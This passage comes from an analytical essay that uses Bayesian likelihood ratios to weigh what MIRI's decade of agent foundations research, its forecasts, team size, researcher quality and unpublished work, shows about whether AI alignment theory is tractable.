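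Logical induction comes closest to removing an obstacle that a full solution would have to overcome, since a machine that reasons about its own computations has to deal with mathematical facts it has not worked out. *Embedded Agency* and Cartesian frames are reformulations, and their worth depends on what later researchers do with them. MIRI did have something useful to show, but it is much harder to say whether a group working on an intractable problem would have produced less.

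### Outside judgments

Outsiders disagreed about the work. When MIRI (2016) answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a staff member listed indirect evidence for readers who could not follow the mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought logical induction important and theoretically interesting. Reviewers for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, had been unimpressed by the preliminary results that led to it. One external reviewer had called a different result an important milestone. No leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's decision theory in any significant way. The disagreement over logical induction is a reason for caution when grading unfinished theory, because the work that reviewers found unimpressive later produced MIRI's best-known result.

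In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a more skeptical assessment of "highly reliable agent design", the part of the agenda that seeks complete and principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making. Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that a mature version of this work would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place. Allowing for other research, he put the chance at about 10%. He knew of no case in which a complete description of this kind had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He also gave weight to the low interest among AI researchers, including the seven computer science professors, the graduate student and Open Philanthropy's own advisors who had reviewed five of MIRI's papers the year before. But he was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant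 step forward for philosophy, and he wanted at least some of the work to continue.

Dewey's 10% is the chance that the work would help *if it reached maturity*, not its tractability. Someone who accepts the figure has a strong reason to doubt that the work will make AI safe, but hardly any reason to think that the theoretical problem cannot be solved. His point about low interest does bear on the record, since he took it as a sign that the work was less likely to be good basic science. He was cautious about this inference because professional philosophers had also shown little interest in the decision theory, which he thought was good.

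The most favorable retrospective comes from a MIRI employee, who gave a personal view in an online discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. The employee said that the agent foundations team was a "slam dunk" at the time it was running, and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee also said that another ambitious research push, in 2020 and 2021, had resulted in essentially nothing, which makes the praise for agent foundations more believable. Still, the employee was talking to possible donors, and ideas can shape a discussion without bringing a solution any closer.

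### Progress against forecasts

MIRI has done better against its own forecasts than its reputation suggests. For several years its researchers predicted how much progress they would make in each area, on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and graded themselves afterwards. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists 15 such forecasts for 2015 to 2017. Progress matched eight of them, exceeded four and fell short of three. It exceeded the forecast most in work on how an agent can trust the reasoning of agents smarter than itself, which was forecast at 1 and graded 4 in both 2016 and 2017. It fell short in work on tolerating designers' errors and on specifying what a system should value.

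Another forecast was more ambitious. In 2015 Soares named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. By October 2016 he judged that logical induction was serious progress on two of them, maybe three.

The grades for 2018 were worse. MIRI matched two of its five forecasts and missed three. But Garrabrant, who had taken over the forecasting, graded only published work, while grades for earlier years had included work not yet written up. More of the 2018 research also stayed unpublished than he had expected. So the only bad year was also the year MIRI changed what it measured. MIRI registered no new forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose.

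All of these assessments are MIRI's own, and most of the forecasts were for progress that it called modest or less. A group can make modest progress every year without getting near its goal. Even so, "slower than forecast" is a poor description of agent foundations up to 2017 and fits the engineering-heavy program much better.

Even where it fits, a missed forecast is fairly weak evidence, because projects that eventually succeed also run late. Suppose that 70% of tractable research projects fall behind their forecasts and 90% of intractable ones do. Then $L$ for falling behind is 0.78. Multiplying this by the 0.7 for having no solution would count much of the same evidence twice, because a late team is also more likely to have no solution yet.

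MIRI's leaders later used a more demanding standard. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that no one in the field, including MIRI, had made much progress relative to what was required. A group can beat all its forecasts and still fall short of this standard.

### Why the work stopped

A group's decision to stop is also evidence about whether the problem is tractable, and its strength depends on why the group stopped. Researchers who run out of ideas are more likely to be working on an intractable problem than researchers who still have some. The problem may well be tractable if they only ran out of time. If a deadline would have ended the work whether or not the problem was tractable, the likelihood ratio for stopping is 1.

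When the agent foundations team left, MIRI mainly cited a lack of time. AI capabilities had advanced rapidly, and Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about whether this type of work would yield significant results soon enough. In a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years away. MIRI no longer thought it likely that AGI was, for example, 30 or more years away.

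The running example shows how much a change like this matters by itself, assuming that the problem is tractable and has the same log-uniform prior as before. With 30 years left, the four researchers can add 120 researcher-years to the 40 they have spent, which gives them a 29% chance of success. With nine years left, they can add only 36, and the chance falls to 13%, although nobody has learned anything about the problem. A leader could reasonably end the program for this reason, and an outsider would be wrong to treat the decision as evidence about how hard the problem is.

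Whether progress is too slow depends on how much is needed as well as how much time is left, and in 2020 Soares had cited both his sense of how far off AGI was and his sense of how hard alignment is. By 2024 he and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. That is a very pessimistic view of the difficulty, and other people at MIRI were more hopeful. An outsider who respects the two men's judgment should give their view some weight. But they formed it partly from the record that the outsider has already taken into account, so only what they know beyond that record should add weight.

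The group does not seem to have run out of ideas. MIRI announced that the researchers would continue their work independently. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured funding, but was getting back to thinking about research. This is only modest evidence, because people who have spent years on a problem are seldom the first to call it hopeless.

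### Unpublished work and insiders' accounts

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly chose to release them. Soares explained that ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this. He accepted that donors would find it harder to judge whether the work was worth supporting. The policy also makes it harder for anyone else to learn from MIRI's record.

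What an outsider observes under such a policy is that MIRI has not *announced* a solution. Let $s$ be the chance that the team would have succeeded by now if the problem is tractable, and let $q$ be the chance that outsiders would have heard about it. Then

$$L = 1 - sq$$

With $s$ at 0.3, as in the earlier examples, $L$ is 0.7 if outsiders would certainly have heard and 0.85 if they had only an even chance of hearing. For a full solution, $q$ is probably high. Soares expected that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach the people who build AI, although he warned that the delays could be very long. For partial results, $q$ is much lower, and MIRI cautioned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. The policy therefore only slightly weakens the evidence from the missing theory of agents, but it makes a short list of publications after 2018 rather weak evidence.

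The tiling problem, on which MIRI had worked for years, is a good example. In 2018 Soares wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to its original version, and that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually. In May 2019 MIRI still described the paper as forthcoming. At that point the original problem was still open in the published papers, and Soares's claim to have solved it rested on a proof that no outsider could check. It seems right for an outsider to have counted the problem as somewhere between open and solved.

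Insiders can report some of what outsiders cannot see, but their reports are not all equally trustworthy. An organization that lives on donations has more to gain from reporting success than failure, so MIRI's admission in 2020 deserves more trust than its earlier optimism. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved in the new program expected it to die soon, and that some of them hoped it would open a way to attack every basic problem in alignment. Two years later he said it had largely failed. He was better placed than almost anyone to judge, and there is no reason to doubt that his earlier optimism was sincere. Even sincere optimism from a well-placed insider is therefore weak evidence, including Wentworth's about his own work.

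## Adjusting for team size and researcher quality

The running example treats all 40 researcher-years in the formula for $L$ as interchangeable. It counts four people working for ten years the same as forty people working for one, regardless of how productive those years were. To estimate the effective effort that went into a problem, an observer has to know how many people worked on it, how much they duplicated each other's work, and how good they were.

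### How many people worked on the problem

MIRI published enough about its staff to check Garrabrant's figure of four. It turned to full-time technical research in 2013. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists three researchers at the start of 2015: Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein. Fallenstein had joined only in March 2014 (MIRI, *Final fundraiser day*, 2015). Four more people joined during 2015, but three of them came in August or later, and Soares moved to a non-research role. The team had six members by the end of the year, but the research time for 2015 added up to only about four researcher-years.

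MIRI employed seven technical researchers in September 2016 (MIRI 2016). It expected to spend about half its time on a new machine learning agenda, so agent foundations probably got four to five researcher-years in 2016.

The later headcounts are much larger and more misleading. At the end of 2019, MIRI (2019) expected its research team to reach 20 in February 2020, nine more than at the end of 2017. But MIRI (2017) had planned to hire mostly software engineers, and MIRI (2018) was recruiting for agent foundations at a much slower pace. The public agent foundations results that MIRI listed for 2018 came mainly from Garrabrant and three other staff members, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists those three among its new hires.

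| Year | MIRI's research staff | Rough researcher-years on agent foundations |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | no figure | 1 |
| 2014 | 3 by the end of the year | 2 |
| 2015 | 3, rising to 6 | 4 |
| 2016 | 7 in September | 4.5 |
| 2017 | about 11 by the end of the year | 4 |
| 2018 | about 14 by the end of the year | 4 |
| 2019 | about 19 by the end of the year | 4 |
| 2020 | 20 expected in February | 4 |
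| 2021 | no figure | 4 |

The right-hand column is a reconstruction, and the entries for 2013, 2014 and 2017 are the least certain. The total is about 32 researcher-years, somewhat below Garrabrant's offhand figure of 40. Outside help may explain the difference. In 2015 MIRI began to pay research associates, who were based at other institutions and spent a good part of their time on its problems, and by September 2016 it had six associates and interns. If they added 1.5 researcher-years a year from 2015 on, the total would be 42, close to Garrabrant's figure.

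An outsider who counted MIRI's whole research team would lower the estimate much further. If the team stayed at 20 after February 2020, it put in about 90 researcher-years by the end of 2021. With a half-chance effort of 50 researcher-years, 90 fruitless ones give an $L$ of 0.29 and lower the 50% in the running example to 22%. The 40 researcher-years that Garrabrant had in mind lower the 50% only to 36.5%.

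Garrabrant also counted only public-facing researchers, since outsiders might not hear of anyone else's success. A researcher whose success had an even chance of becoming public counts for roughly half a researcher. With $M$ at 50, forty such researcher-years give the same $L$ as 17 fully visible ones. Even secretive researchers who were looking for a complete theory of agents should count almost fully toward the effort spent on one, because such a theory would probably have come out eventually. Most of the engineers MIRI hired after 2017 were not looking for one. Researchers should be discounted more heavily when the absence of partial results is the evidence. This discount also applies to the four agent foundations researchers, because MIRI had been withholding many of its results since early 2017.

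Staff turnover also complicates the adjustment. In the exchange with Wentworth, Garrabrant divided MIRI's agent foundations work into three eras, with an almost complete change of people between them. One era ran from 2014 to 2016 and another began in 2017. The record is therefore closer to two successive teams working for about three and five years than to one team of four working for a decade. New people need time to learn what their predecessors knew, which lowers the effective effort. They may also be less attached to their predecessors' assumptions, which would make the decade a somewhat better test of the problem.

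### Why forty people for one year are not four people for ten

Forty people are unlikely to get as far in one year as four people would in ten years. Some of the forty will duplicate each other's work, and some tasks can't start until others are finished.

Logical induction is a good example of work that had to wait for an earlier result. According to MIRI, in late 2015 the researchers split the problem of reasoning about unproved mathematical statements into two subproblems. One was to respect known logical relationships, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims sum to at most 1. The other was to respect observed patterns, such as how often each digit has turned up in pi so far. The researchers found an algorithm for each subproblem, but the two seemed incompatible. The obvious next step was to look for one procedure that solved both, and in 2016 this led to logical induction.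 Another thirty people in 2014 might have found the split sooner, but they could not have started looking for a combined solution until someone had found it.

A simple way to allow for this is to raise the number of people, $N$, to a power $b$ before multiplying by the number of years, $T$:

$$\text{effective effort} = N^b \times T$$

If $b$ is 1, people's work adds up. If $b$ is 0.5, four people accomplish twice as much per year as one person, and sixteen accomplish four times as much. The table gives effective effort in years of one person working alone. Its last column applies the constant-rate model to a hard problem, on which a team of four would need 125 years (500 researcher-years) for an even chance of success.

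| $b$ | Four people, ten years | Forty people, one year | Forty people, ten years | Chance that forty people succeed within ten years, if the problem is tractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 400 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 28 | 16 | 159 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6.3 | 63 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 2.1 | 21 | 8% |

Setting $b$ to 0.5 reduces the effective effort of MIRI's decade from 40 to 20, but whether this makes its lack of a solution weaker evidence depends on how the observer chose the half-chance effort, $M$. If $M$ is 50 years of one person working alone, $L$ rises from 0.57 to 0.76, and the evidence is weaker. But an observer who chose 50 by imagining a team like MIRI's had in mind four people working for 12.5 years, which is an effective effort of 25 when $b$ is 0.5. MIRI's effort and the half-chance effort are then both halved, so $L$ is still 0.57.

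Duplication therefore matters mainly when an observer uses one small team's record to judge a team of a different size. Garrabrant told Wentworth to react at least as strongly as if four people had pursued his program for five years. That equals 20 years of work by one person if $b$ is 1, ten years if $b$ is 0.5, and not quite seven if $b$ is 0.2. Duplication also affects how much progress to expect if the subgoal gets much more attention in the next decade, as Garrabrant hoped. Another decade of work by four people would give a 5% chance of solving the hard problem in the table. Ten times as many people would raise that chance to 43% if their work simply added up, but only to 8% if $b$ is 0.2.

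#### Estimates of the exponent

Growth economists have estimated this exponent many times, because it affects how much a country gains from spending more on research. They call the duplication the "stepping-on-toes effect". *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, which means that doubling the resources raises the output of new knowledge by only about 15%. Estimates tend to be higher when a study measures research resources by labor, as the formula above does, and lower when its sample contains only rich countries. The paper also found some evidence of publication bias.

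An exponent of 0.2 is probably too pessimistic for four people in one office. The figure comes from growth economics, which studies whole economies, where rival companies can spend years on the same invention without telling each other. Four colleagues who talk every day can divide up the work. The figure is more relevant to a field of forty people in a dozen organizations, some of which keep their results private.

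MIRI never published an estimate of $b$, but its hiring plans give some idea of what it expected. In 2016 it planned to grow to 13–17 technical researchers and then probably stop trying to expand. It later explained that it had needed people whose taste in research questions was an extremely close fit, whereas its newer program would scale much better with more people. A shortage of suitable people, like duplication, lowers $b$ because each additional hire is likely to contribute less than the one before.

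MIRI then nearly doubled its research team in two years, which made the newer program something of a test of whether more researchers would speed up progress. Afterward, Soares said that progress in 2019 had been slower than expected, although MIRI remained optimistic that more staff would speed it up. This is weak evidence for a low exponent even in work that MIRI had considered easy to scale. It is weak because many of the new staff had only recently joined, and nobody knows how a smaller team would have done.

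For a group of MIRI's size, a $b$ between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable. Someone who expects a much larger field to complete the research should use a lower $b$, or at least check whether they would still be optimistic with one.

### How good the researchers were

A better team's failure is stronger evidence that a problem is hard. To put this into the formula, multiply the team's researcher-years by a quality factor $k$:

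$$L = 2^{-kE/M}$$

A team with $k = 2$ does as much work in one year as the reference team does in two. If $E = 40$ and $M = 50$, then $k = 1.9$ gives $L = 0.35$, which lowers the chance that the problem is tractable from 50% to 26%. With $k = 0.1$, $L$ is 0.95 and the chance falls only to 49%.

The natural reference team is whoever will do the work next. Wentworth needs to know how much MIRI's researchers would get done in a year on a problem like his, compared with himself and the people he is counting on, rather than with physicists or software engineers.

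#### The evidence about MIRI

The most thorough outside assessment of the researchers is Open Philanthropy's, made in 2016 before it decided on a grant. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The technical advisors considered the five results under review together, and their impression was that an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might have produced as much in one to three years.

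MIRI's staff spent roughly seven researcher-years on agent foundations during the 18 months the review covered. Taken literally, the comparison implies a $k$ between about 0.14 and 0.43 relative to an unsupervised graduate student. That range is surely too low, because the five results were only a selection, and Open Philanthropy had asked for one that favored newer staff. It also wanted to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, because he was one of its advisors.

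Still, if $k$ was 0.3, then $L$ is 0.85, and the chance that the problem is tractable falls only from 50% to 46%. The more MIRI's researchers were at fault, the less their record shows about the problem. Yet people with a low opinion of those researchers often also cite that record as a sign that agent foundations is hopeless.

Judging MIRI's researchers by their output is also partly circular. Meager output could come from a weak team or a hard problem, and an observer who has already blamed the team can't use the same output as evidence about the problem. The team's performance on other tasks would be more informative, and that evidence is more favorable to MIRI. Reflective oracles, a tool for studying agents that reason about equally powerful agents, were partly developed at MIRI. Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers used them to solve what MIRI called a longstanding open problem in game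 theory. An outside reviewer for Open Philanthropy thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work in a paper on machine-checked proofs.

MIRI's researchers also did well against others in their field. MIRI reported that in the first four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize, Garrabrant placed first in round one and second in round two, research associate Vanessa Kosoy won round three, and Garrabrant and Demski shared first place in round four with Alex Turner, who was not listed as MIRI staff. This comparison suits Wentworth's purposes because the other entrants are the sort of people who might take up the problem next. But the field was tiny, and the prize's judges may have shared MIRI's view of what good work looks like.

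#### Why the usual measures may not transfer

In established sciences, a small minority of researchers writes a large share of the influential papers, so an observer could try to estimate $k$ from publications, citations or academic credentials. MIRI's team had strong credentials. Three hires it announced in August 2015 were a mathematician with a doctorate from Berkeley, another about to finish one at UCLA, and a former Google engineer with a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who then postponed his start.

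Such measures work because many people in an established field roughly agree on which questions are worth answering. A mathematician who proves a famous conjecture did not first have to work out that it was worth proving. In agent foundations, choosing the question is much of the work, and there are no awards for doing it well. MIRI insisted on research taste, which suggests that it did not consider mathematical talent sufficient.

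Citations depend on a community of readers, and the field hardly had one. Open Philanthropy found few people with the right background to evaluate MIRI's work, and it could get only one outside reviewer for one of the papers. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If the prediction was right, an unimpressed review was almost no evidence about MIRI's progress. But the prediction also suited MIRI, because it would excuse a poor review.

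Christiano had thought about the relevant topics for longer than Open Philanthropy's other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about the work. Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the problem. Another possible explanation is that people who find a line of research promising are more likely to keep thinking about it.

Open Philanthropy soon changed its assessment. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, after a grant of $500,000 the year before. A main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom others in that field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy remained skeptical that MIRI's research was valuable, but this one review improved its view considerably. An estimate of quality that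 can change so much in about a year is imprecise.

#### What uncertainty about quality does

Suppose that an observer thinks the team was equally likely to have had a $k$ of 0.1 or 1.9. The average is 1, so it may seem that the observer can ignore quality and use the original $L$ of 0.574. But the average has to be over the likelihood ratios, not the quality factors:

$$L = \frac{2^{-0.08} + 2^{-1.52}}{2} = \frac{0.946 + 0.349}{2} = 0.647$$

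When the team's quality is uncertain, its lack of progress is weaker evidence than if the team were known to be average, so the chance that the problem is tractable falls to 39% instead of 36.5%. The possibility of a very bad team lowers the chance of success more than the possibility of a very good one raises it, because effort beyond what a strong team needs to solve the problem doesn't raise the chance of success further.

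The effect is larger if quality is as uneven as it seems to be in other sciences. If the team has a 90% chance of a $k$ of 0.1 and a 10% chance of a $k$ of 9.1, which again averages 1, then $L$ is 0.85. Nearly all of the team's chance of success came from the possibility that it was exceptional, so its failure is mostly evidence that it was not.

In the version with equal chances, the failure also lowers the observer's opinion of the team. If the problem is tractable, the chance that the team was the weaker kind rises from 50% to 0.946/(0.946 + 0.349), or 73%. This matters for deciding whom to fund next. The team began with a 35% chance of solving a tractable problem with 40 researcher-years, but after the failure it has only a 21% chance of solving it with another 40. A new team, whose quality is equally uncertain but unrelated to the old team's, still has a 35% chance. These chances fall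 to about 8% for the old team and 14% for the new one after allowing for the possibility that the problem is intractable.

Part of the pessimism that a failure justifies is therefore about the people who failed. Wentworth can ignore that part when he judges his own work, but his overall forecast has to include it because he was counting on MIRI's researchers for some of the progress.

### "If this team could not do it, who could?"

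People who admire MIRI sometimes draw the opposite conclusion. MIRI's researchers were very able, took the problem seriously before almost anyone else, and worked on it for years. These admirers argue that if MIRI's researchers could not solve it, nobody else is likely to.

In terms of the formula, the claim is that $k$ was well above 1 compared with anyone who might try next. If $k$ was 1.9, the chance that the problem is tractable falls sharply, to 26%. But the argument treats quality as a property of individual researchers. How much a team gets done also depends on what its members read, which tools they use, and how they organize the work. Very able people can have a low $k$ if they spend years rediscovering known results.

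Kosoy, who won the third round of the prize, made roughly this criticism of MIRI. In an online discussion, she said that it had made important progress in agent foundations but had missed an opportunity to do much more. She thought that MIRI had been something of an echo chamber, too influenced by its founders' views, and that it was poorly organized. She also thought that it had chosen problems to suit its tools rather than the reverse, and that out of hubris it had not engaged enough with earlier research. When someone asked for examples, she named learning theory, complexity theory and control theory, established mathematical fields that study learning from data, the resources that computations need, and how to steer systems toward a target.

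Kosoy knew MIRI well, having worked for it for years as a paid associate. She said she had mostly not felt comfortable voicing such criticism while MIRI was paying her, although it had never pressured her to keep quiet. But her own research program draws on the fields she accused MIRI of neglecting, including learning theory, so she would naturally think MIRI should have used them more.

Some of MIRI's publications support her. In 2017 Kosoy built on logical induction to create what MIRI called a cleaner way to model complex environments, based purely on learning theory. Demski, a core member of the team, moved toward an approach to decision theory more like hers around December 2018, about five years into the program. The classical approach he moved away from treats learning and deciding as separate problems. But the neglect was only partial. One of the papers that led to logical induction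 is about online learning, a branch of learning theory, and MIRI had recruited two prominent AI professors, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, as advisors.

Her complaint about organization is harder to assess. MIRI described its management structure as pretty flat and took pride in letting researchers follow their own views of the problem. The mathematical work especially depended on individual taste. This freedom may be sensible when nobody knows the right direction, because it keeps one person's mistake from misdirecting the whole group. But Open Philanthropy's advisors thought supervision would have made their hypothetical graduate student substantially more productive. If the same is true of MIRI's researchers, a better-run group of equally talented people would have had a higher $k$.

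Suppose that better reading and better organization would have doubled what MIRI got done. Relative to a well-run group, its $k$ was then 0.5, $L$ is 0.76, and the chance that the problem is tractable falls to 43%. The admirers' 26% and this 43% come from the same record and the same researchers. (Kosoy also thought that people had read too much into MIRI's giving up, which is a separate point about how far the lesson extends.)

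Later work could show who is closer to the truth. If people trained in learning theory or control theory take up problems that MIRI left open and get much further per researcher-year, MIRI's methods were holding it back. If several well-read and well-organized groups get stuck in the same places, the admirers will seem right that the problems are hard, though perhaps not that MIRI was uniquely able.

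Specialists in the fields that Kosoy named could get a first indication now by going through MIRI's published results and counting how many had close equivalents in the earlier literature. If many did, much of the 40 researcher-years went into repeating earlier work, and the effective effort was well below 40. If few did, her charge of neglect would be much weaker, and MIRI's record would count more heavily against the next program.

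## Telling a wrong approach from a hard problem

A team whose approach cannot work will fail however able and well organized its members are. The running example assumed that the approach could work. Without that assumption, an observer has to ask how likely the team was to pick an approach that could work.

Call that chance $v$, and let $M$ be the half-chance effort for an approach that can work. If the problem is tractable, the team can still be without a solution in two ways. Its approach may be wrong, which has probability $1-v$ and makes failure certain. Or the approach may be right and need more time. Adding the two gives

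$$L = (1 - v) + v \times 2^{-E/M}$$

With $v$ at 0.3 and the usual 40 researcher-years and $M$ of 50, $L$ is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.574, or 0.872. The chance that the problem is tractable falls from 50% to 46.6%. If the team's approach were certain to be workable, it would fall to 36.5%. More unsuccessful work on the same approach lowers the chance only a little further. It is still 41.8% after 200 researcher-years and can never go below 41.2%, because $L$ is always at least 0.7.

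| Chance that the approach can work ($v$) | $L$ after 40 researcher-years | Chance the problem is tractable | Lowest possible $L$ | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.957 | 48.9% | 0.9 | 47.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.872 | 46.6% | 0.7 | 41.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.745 | 42.7% | 0.4 | 28.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.617 | 38.2% | 0.1 | 9.1% |

The failure is stronger evidence against the approach than against the problem's tractability. With $v$ at 0.3, the chance that the problem is tractable and this approach can solve it falls from 15% to 9%, a loss of nearly two-fifths.

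Excusing a failed program on the grounds that its approach was probably wrong also gives a reason to doubt the next program. Someone who gives a capable team only a 30% chance of picking a workable approach should, by default, give the next team 30% as well. A new team with an independent approach and another 40 researcher-years then has about a 6% chance of solving the problem. The observer who was sure that the first approach could work updated much more on its failure, but still gives the next 40 researcher-years a 15.5% chance of success. Anyone who excuses MIRI this way but remains optimistic about Wentworth needs some reason to think that his approach is better than a typical one.

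### When to go back to an abandoned approach

The formula treats the problem as either solvable at a known speed or unsolvable. In practice, researchers don't know the speed either, so a year without success leaves them unsure whether to change approach or keep going. The economist Nicholas Wu, in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), works out what they should do.

In Wu's model, a researcher starts with no ideas and can pay a fixed cost at any time to think of a new approach. Each approach is either valid or flawed. The researcher cannot tell which, and whether one is valid is independent of whether the others are. The problem is either easy or hard, and the researcher cannot observe that either. Work on a valid approach succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds. The researcher has one unit of effort to divide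 among approaches at each moment and wants to succeed as soon as possible.

Suppose first that the researcher knows how hard the problem is. The best policy is then to put up to a fixed amount of effort into one approach and, if it hasn't worked, think of another and give it the same limit. The researcher never returns to an old approach. Failure on a later approach gives no information about the old one, and a new approach takes as much effort to think of as before and is just as likely to be valid, so the reasons for moving on still hold.

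When the difficulty is unknown, failure on a second approach also changes the researcher's view of the first. The second failure is a sign that the problem is hard, which makes the first failure less surprising even if the first approach was valid. The first approach therefore looks more likely to be valid than it did when the researcher dropped it.

In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem has a 50% chance of being hard, and valid approaches work half as fast on a hard problem. One unit of time is the average time a valid approach needs on a hard problem. Under the best policy, the researcher spends 1.06 units on the first approach and then 1.06 on the second. The table, calculated from these figures, shows how the researcher's beliefs change.

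| | At the start | After work on the first approach | After equal work on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is hard | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| Chance that the first approach is valid | 75% | 41% | 43% |
| Expected successes per unit of time on the first approach | 1.125 | 0.518 | 0.516 |
| Expected successes per unit of time on a new approach | 1.125 | 1.050 | 0.981 |

The last two rows show why the researcher returns to the old approach. It is now more likely to be valid, but the researcher also expects slower progress, so it is no more promising overall. A new approach, however, has lost more of its appeal, and finding one still takes resources. The researcher therefore does best to split effort between the two old approaches from 2.12 to 2.25, before starting a third. In general, the researcher alternates between working only on the newest approach and dividing effort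 among all of them, and gives each approach more effort in total before looking for another.

Wu extends the result to broader notions of difficulty, but only where a hard problem calls for more patience with each approach than an easy one does. He also notes that researchers can return to an earlier approach even when they know how hard the problem is, if some approaches look better than others from the start. A researcher who tries the best ideas first eventually has only poor ones left, and may then prefer to give an early favorite more time.

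#### Slow problems and impossible ones

In the model, a hard problem can be one that valid approaches solve slowly or one that they cannot solve at all, and the outcome depends on which. If hard only means slow, the researcher never stops looking for new approaches. When a fixed set of approaches keeps failing, the researcher eventually suspects that they are all flawed, and working on a flawed approach teaches the researcher nothing about the problem. The estimated chance that the problem is hard therefore rises at first, then gradually returns to its starting value.

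Suppose $M$ is 50 if the problem is easy and 500 if it is hard, $v$ is 0.3, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. After 40 researcher-years without success on one approach, the chance that the problem is easy is 47%. After 200 it falls to 44%. After 2,000 it is back up to 49%, because by then a valid approach would probably have worked even if the problem were hard.

If hard means impossible, there is no such recovery. Each exhausted approach lowers the chance that the problem is solvable, and the researcher eventually stops trying new ones. This case matches the question of tractability, and the formula for $L$ above then gives the chance of failure on the solvable problem.

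MIRI's decision to keep supporting agent foundations after its second program had largely failed roughly parallels the return. If both programs faced the same underlying difficulty, the second failure was some reason to think that agent foundations had needed more time, but no reason to expect quicker results from it, as the third row of the table shows. The parallel doesn't hold if the cause was MIRI's execution or its underlying theory, since either could have damaged both programs even if the problem wasn't hard.

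### Approaches that share a flaw

$L$ can fall below 0.7 if people try other approaches. Three independent approaches, each with a 0.3 chance of being workable and each pursued to exhaustion without success, give an $L$ of 0.7³, or 0.343. The chance that the problem is tractable then falls from 50% to about 26%.

But suppose that all three teams rely on the same assumption, which has a 70% chance of being false, and that any of them would succeed if it were true. Then they succeed or fail together, so the second and third failures add no evidence beyond the first. After all three have failed, $L$ is still 0.7 and the chance of tractability is still 41%.

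Replying to the pessimism in MIRI's 2024 strategy update, a commenter guessed that perhaps 10 to 20 people had tried to solve alignment directly, by forming original lines of attack, and said that many of them shared similar basic assumptions about what the problem consists of. The commenter did not think this was overwhelming evidence that the situation was hopeless, and said substantial progress within ten years still seemed possible.

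An example with 15 lines of attack shows how much each half matters. In the independent case, each line has a 0.3 chance of being workable. In the shared case, the common assumptions have a 0.5 chance of being right, and if they are, each line has a 0.6 chance of being workable, so each line still has a 0.3 chance overall. The table gives $L$, with the resulting chance of tractability in brackets.

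| Effort on each of 15 lines | Independent lines | Lines with shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 researcher-years | 0.74 (42%) | 0.77 (44%) |
| 50 researcher-years | 0.09 (8%) | 0.50 (33%) |
| To exhaustion | 0.005 (0.5%) | 0.50 (33%) |

If 10 to 20 people have each spent five researcher-years on original work, which may be generous, their shared assumptions hardly matter, because so little work has been done that the evidence is weak anyway. The assumptions would matter more in a larger field. If hundreds of people joined with the same background, their failure could never push $L$ below 0.5, whereas the failure of as many people working independently would come close to settling the question. The commenter's recommendation to support people who develop their own angles on the problem therefore makes sense both because they might solve it and because we would learn more from their results.

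MIRI's own description of the field partly supports the commenter. In the update, MIRI says that the field has mostly worked on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or in ways that assume those difficulties away. If so, most of the field's effort should count for very little in $E$, and its lack of progress cannot be much evidence about how hard the core difficulties are. MIRI may still be right that a solution will not arrive in time, since a field that isn't working on a problem is unlikely to solve it.

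#### The search for the ether

The commenter's example of a shared flaw is the ether, the medium that physicists in the late 1800s believed carried light waves. The commenter wrote that these physicists were so committed to the idea of absolute rest that they searched for the ether for decades. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the final step, even after Einstein published it.

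The ether example shows that a shared assumption can hold back a much larger and stronger field than AI alignment. It also shows that what an observer should infer from failure depends on which problem they have in mind. Experimenters were trying to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, which was impossible. Someone in 1900 who inferred from their failures that nobody would ever succeed would have been right, but if they had also inferred that nobody would find a good theory of light and moving bodies, they would have been proved wrong within five years.

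The ether example is a weaker guide to agent foundations than it seems, though. The physicists' failures were measurements, and each null result ruled out some version of the ether theory and gave theorists a fact that any replacement had to explain. A failure to find a theory of agents gives the next researcher much less information. The commenter also chose a case that everyone knows ended well. In 1900 it would have been hard to distinguish from a case in which there was no better set of concepts to find, and those cases seldom become famous.

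According to the comment, conceptual progress often looks like one person doing something odd until the finished work appears, as with Newton, Darwin and Einstein. If that is the usual pattern, a lack of visible partial results should count for less than it would in a field that advances by steady increments.

### Whether a lack of better approaches is itself evidence

A pessimist can answer that researchers may share these assumptions because there are no better ones. People have strong reasons to look for a better starting point, so the field's failure to find one is evidence that none exists.

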